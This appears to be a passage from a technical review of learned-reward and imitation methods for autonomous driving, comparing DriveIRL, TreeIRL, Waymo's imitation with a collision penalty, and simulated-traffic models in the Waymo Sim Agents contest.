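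Such a result is hard to rely on, because a planner with a longer horizon would remove the benefit and the same mistake could be harmful in another task. A car maker also might not want a car to squeeze in ahead of someone determined to stay in front, even if doing so scores well under this reward. Swamy and colleagues expect networks to do better eventually if they have enough data from the right situations. The reward a car collects does not measure how well it predicts people, so closed-loop tests that compare predictors should report both reward and prediction accuracy.

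### A learned reward on the Las Vegas Strip

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system developed at the self-driving company Motional and used to drive a real car. DriveIRL chooses the car's path using a learned reward and forecasts other cars using a conservative car-following formula.

At each moment, a hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter rejects any trajectory that would leave a gap of less than 1.5 metres to the vehicle ahead if the car followed it for one second and then braked firmly while the other vehicles braked hard. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

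The network learned its scores from human driving in Las Vegas, using the maximum-entropy formula over the list of proposed trajectories. The dataset, including the test data, covered about 556 hours. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed lane changes, so the task was mainly to choose a speed.

To limit compounding error, they shifted the car's starting position and speed at random during training, so that the network would learn to recover from deviations. Without this noise, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, and tailgating from 1.5% to 5.5%. The proposed trajectories also lead back to the lane centre, which limits how far errors can build up, whatever the network has learned.

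The choice of features mattered more for the safety of the learned reward. The collision rate rose to 5.5% when the researchers removed time to collision from the network's input, and to 3.6% when they instead stopped excluding possibly unsafe trajectories from the examples that the network learned to prefer.

On the test data, DriveIRL had a collision rate of 0.1% with the filter and 0.3% without it, compared with 0.5% for the Intelligent Driver Model. The only other baseline drove at constant speed. The comparison included no directly trained network, and the test data came from the same city as the training data.

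Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Strip, and the safety driver intervened twice because of the car's behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it. These distances are too short to show much about either version's safety.

### Adding a tree search

Motional has since published a larger test. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces DriveIRL's fixed generator with a tree search, which simulates many sequences of braking and acceleration and concentrates on the promising ones. A hand-written reward for safety, progress and comfort guides the search, and the learned reward then picks the most human-like of 100 candidates. Like DriveIRL in these tests, TreeIRL forecasts other drivers with PBP, a directly trained trajectory predictor.

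The table compares four planners on public roads in Las Vegas and in 134 simulated scenarios where another car cut in abruptly at short range.

| Planner | Collision rate, hard cut-ins | Miles on the road | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 34% | 64 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 16% | 88 | 6.8 |
| Tree search alone | 31% | 116 | 7.7 |
| TreeIRL | 19% | 268 | 17.9 |

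DriveIRL crashed in a third of the hard cut-ins when it relied on the learned reward alone for safety. Adding the filter halved this rate but made the car brake abruptly and drive slowly.

The most useful comparison for learned preferences is between TreeIRL and its tree search alone, because they differ mainly in whether the learned reward is used to choose among candidate trajectories. With the reward, the car went 2.3 times as far between takeovers, and jerky driving was almost five times rarer. But judging by the mileages, each planner had only about 15 takeovers, so the true ratio of distances between takeovers could be anywhere from just over 1 to nearly 5.

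Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as nearly 100 times safer than DriveIRL, but overall, safety drivers took over about 12 times less often with TreeIRL. The larger figure fits takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, which happened every 2.6 miles with DriveIRL and not at all in TreeIRL's 268 miles. Later simulations showed that safety drivers sometimes took over when no crash would have followed.

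The researchers also let PBP drive the car in simulation, which gives a rough closed-loop comparison between a direct predictor and a learned reward. Over 7,051 scenarios, PBP had a collision rate of 5% and DriveIRL 1%. PBP also left the drivable area and ran red lights more often. However, PBP could output any path, while DriveIRL chose from trajectories that followed the route. To separate the effect of the learned reward from the effect of this restriction, PBP would have to choose from the same trajectories. The researchers didn't include PBP in the cut-in and road tests, so its performance under harder conditions is unknown.

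A missing feature can also matter more once a car acts on a reward. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested a planner derived from DriveIRL on private ground. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time. Later analysis showed that the learned planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, because it had no suitable input features for cyclists. Separate rule-based systems had stopped the car. At another spot, the planner repeatedly braked for a stopped vehicle that did not exist. Watching the car from outside would not have revealed either fault.

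### Imitation with a hand-written penalty

Waymo tested another way to make an imitating model robust. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a network to imitate human driving while also earning reward in a simulator. (This is a different group from the two Lu groups mentioned earlier.) The combined objective is

expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded actions

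where λ sets how much imitation counts. Where recordings are plentiful, imitation guides the network. In situations that the recordings do not cover, only the reward does.

The researchers wrote this reward by hand, so it provides no evidence about whether inferred preferences generalise. The reward penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. Everything else that makes driving look human has to come from imitation.

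Lu and colleagues trained their models on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A classifier ranked ten-second scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to have a collision or near miss in them. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each model hit something or left the road. Adversarial imitation works like adversarial IRL but does not recover a separate reward function.

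| Method | All scenes | Hardest 1% | Hardest 1%, after training on the hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4.4 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial imitation | 2.5 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Hand-written reward only | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Imitation and hand-written reward | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The first two columns come closest to a test of shift, because the models trained on ordinary driving and were then tested on scenes that are rare in it. The cloned network's failure rate more than doubled and adversarial imitation's almost tripled, while the combined method's hardly changed. On ordinary scenes, however, adversarial imitation was safer than the combined method. The reported 38% reduction in failures compares the combined method with adversarial imitation on the hardest 1% of scenes, after both had trained on the hardest 10%.

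The combined method improved safety but made less progress. After training on difficult scenes, it covered 88% of the distance that the human drivers had, compared with 97% for adversarial imitation. Adding a small reward for progress closed much of this gap without a large loss of safety.

A simple penalty thus made an imitating network much more robust in dangerous scenes. The penalty covers collisions and road edges, which most inferred driving rewards also include. A preference-based model would have to outperform the imitating network with this penalty to show that inferring the reward is worth the effort.

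### Replayed traffic cannot react

In the simulations by Lu, Phan-Minh, Tomov and their colleagues, the automated car chose its own actions, but everyone else followed a recording. The vehicle behind may therefore hit the car if it brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, and other drivers won't make room if it cuts in.

This affects the collision counts. Lu and colleagues inspected 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of adversarial imitation. In 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of adversarial imitation's, another road user hit the car after it had departed from the recording. Tomov and colleagues count only collisions that their car could have avoided by slowing down, and they limit simulations to about 20 seconds so they end before the car strays too far from the recording.

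Replayed drivers also can't make room for the car, the reaction that accounted for the difference in the merging experiment. A model that predicts this reaction therefore has no advantage in replay. These simulations can show whether a model recovers from its own errors, but not whether it predicts how people respond to the car.

### Simulated drivers in 2025 and 2026

Realistic tests therefore need simulated drivers who react. The main contest is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, in which a model receives about a second of traffic and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users at once (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

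The contest's realism score is based on features such as speed, distance to others and distance to the road edge. If a car's speed at a given moment is in the same range as the recording in 8 of the 32 versions, the model gets a probability of 0.25 for that speed. The score combines these probabilities over road users, moments and features. A model can therefore score well by making the real outcome likely, even if some versions differ from it.

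Many entrants start with SMART, a network that predicts traffic one short movement at a time, and then train it further in closed loop. One method, CAT-K, does this without a reward. It lets the network drive and, at each step, picks the move closest to the recording from the network's most likely moves, so the network trains on situations slightly off the recorded path.

In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) instead use reinforcement learning, with the contest's realism score as the reward. They argue that distance to the recording makes a poor reward in closed loop, because once a simulated car has drifted into a dangerous situation, returning abruptly to the recorded path may be the least realistic response.

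| Model | Realism score |
|---|---|
| SMART, retrained | 0.7824 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7856 |
| TrajTok | 0.7861 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 |

The differences are tiny, and RLFTSim's lead over TrajTok is barely larger than chance could produce. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that progress may look slow partly because the score no longer separates good simulators well. They also trained on the score that decides the ranking. On the validation data, training raised this score while the distance to the recording grew slightly, from 1.30 to 1.32 metres.

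They also tried hand-written penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Used alone, these lowered realism from 0.7804 to 0.7786. This is consistent with Waymo's result because the two studies measured different things, and a penalty can prevent crashes without making the traffic more realistic.

The contest scores only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a second test that counts collisions, departures from the road and rule violations among everyone moving in the scene. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *ForSim* that an earlier fine-tuning method still relied on simulations in which other traffic hardly reacted. They update the other vehicles' predictions at every step and report better safety with no loss of realism.

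None of these methods infers drivers' preferences or uses them to plan on a new road, although the realism score compares features of simulated and recorded driving, much as early IRL did. Scale may be one reason. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* reports that adversarial training becomes unstable with many vehicles, because each vehicle's behaviour depends on the others' and the discriminator's feedback becomes noisy.

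### When ending the simulation pays

Konstantinidis and colleagues learned a reward for simulated traffic in closed loop, but they also adjusted it so that longer runs earned more. The reward's formula shows why this was necessary.

If D is the discriminator's probability that a movement came from a real driver, the reward for that movement is

log D − log(1 − D)

The discriminator usually recognises simulated driving, so the reward tends to be negative. At D = 0.2 it is about −1.4 per step. A car that crashes at once and ends the run therefore gets a higher total reward (−1.4) than one that drives for 100 steps (−140).

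An earlier version of the method added a fixed bonus of 5 to the reward at every step, which would make each step in this example worth +3.6 and reward the car for surviving. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the bonus during training to keep the average reward at a chosen level. They explain that with a fixed bonus, rewards fall as the discriminator improves, so the car has less incentive to avoid crashing.

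Self-play uses no human recordings at all. In Gigaflow, one network controls every car and learns from a hand-written reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues report that it drove more than 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation and then achieved leading results on three driving benchmarks it had not trained on. Generalising this well does not make the network a good predictor of people. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, their own version of Gigaflow strayed 8.4 metres from the human driver's path on average, compared with 3.9 for PBP and 3.5 for DriveIRL. Their version also left the drivable area far more often than any other planner, so it may not have matched the original.

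### Has any test isolated the learned reward?

A test would isolate the effect of inferring a reward if it compared two models that differed only in whether they inferred one, in unfamiliar situations where other drivers could react. None of the closed-loop studies meets all of these conditions.

| Study | Source of the reward | Main comparison | What was unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | Inferred from a simulated driver | A network without the same features | Simulated drivers with other habits |
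| Phan-Minh and colleagues | Inferred, behind a hand-written filter | A car-following formula | Nothing by design |
| Tomov and colleagues | Hand-written for the search, inferred for the final choice | The same search alone | Nothing by design, though some cut-ins were rare |
| Lu and colleagues | Hand-written | Imitation alone | Rare, dangerous scenes in the same city |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | The contest's realism score | Other ways to fine-tune | Nothing by design |
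| Konstantinidis and colleagues | Inferred, with a bonus for surviving | The same network, cloned | Another dataset, with new countries |

Konstantinidis and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison for simulated traffic, but they did not train their cloned network in closed loop. CAT-K shows that closed-loop training is possible without a reward, and training the cloned network that way would make the comparison much fairer.

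The merging experiment is the closest test of a car that plans around other drivers, but those drivers were simulated and maximised a reward even when their habits broke the model's assumptions. None of these studies tested whether an inferred reward predicts how real people react to an automated car on an unfamiliar road better than a modern direct predictor does.
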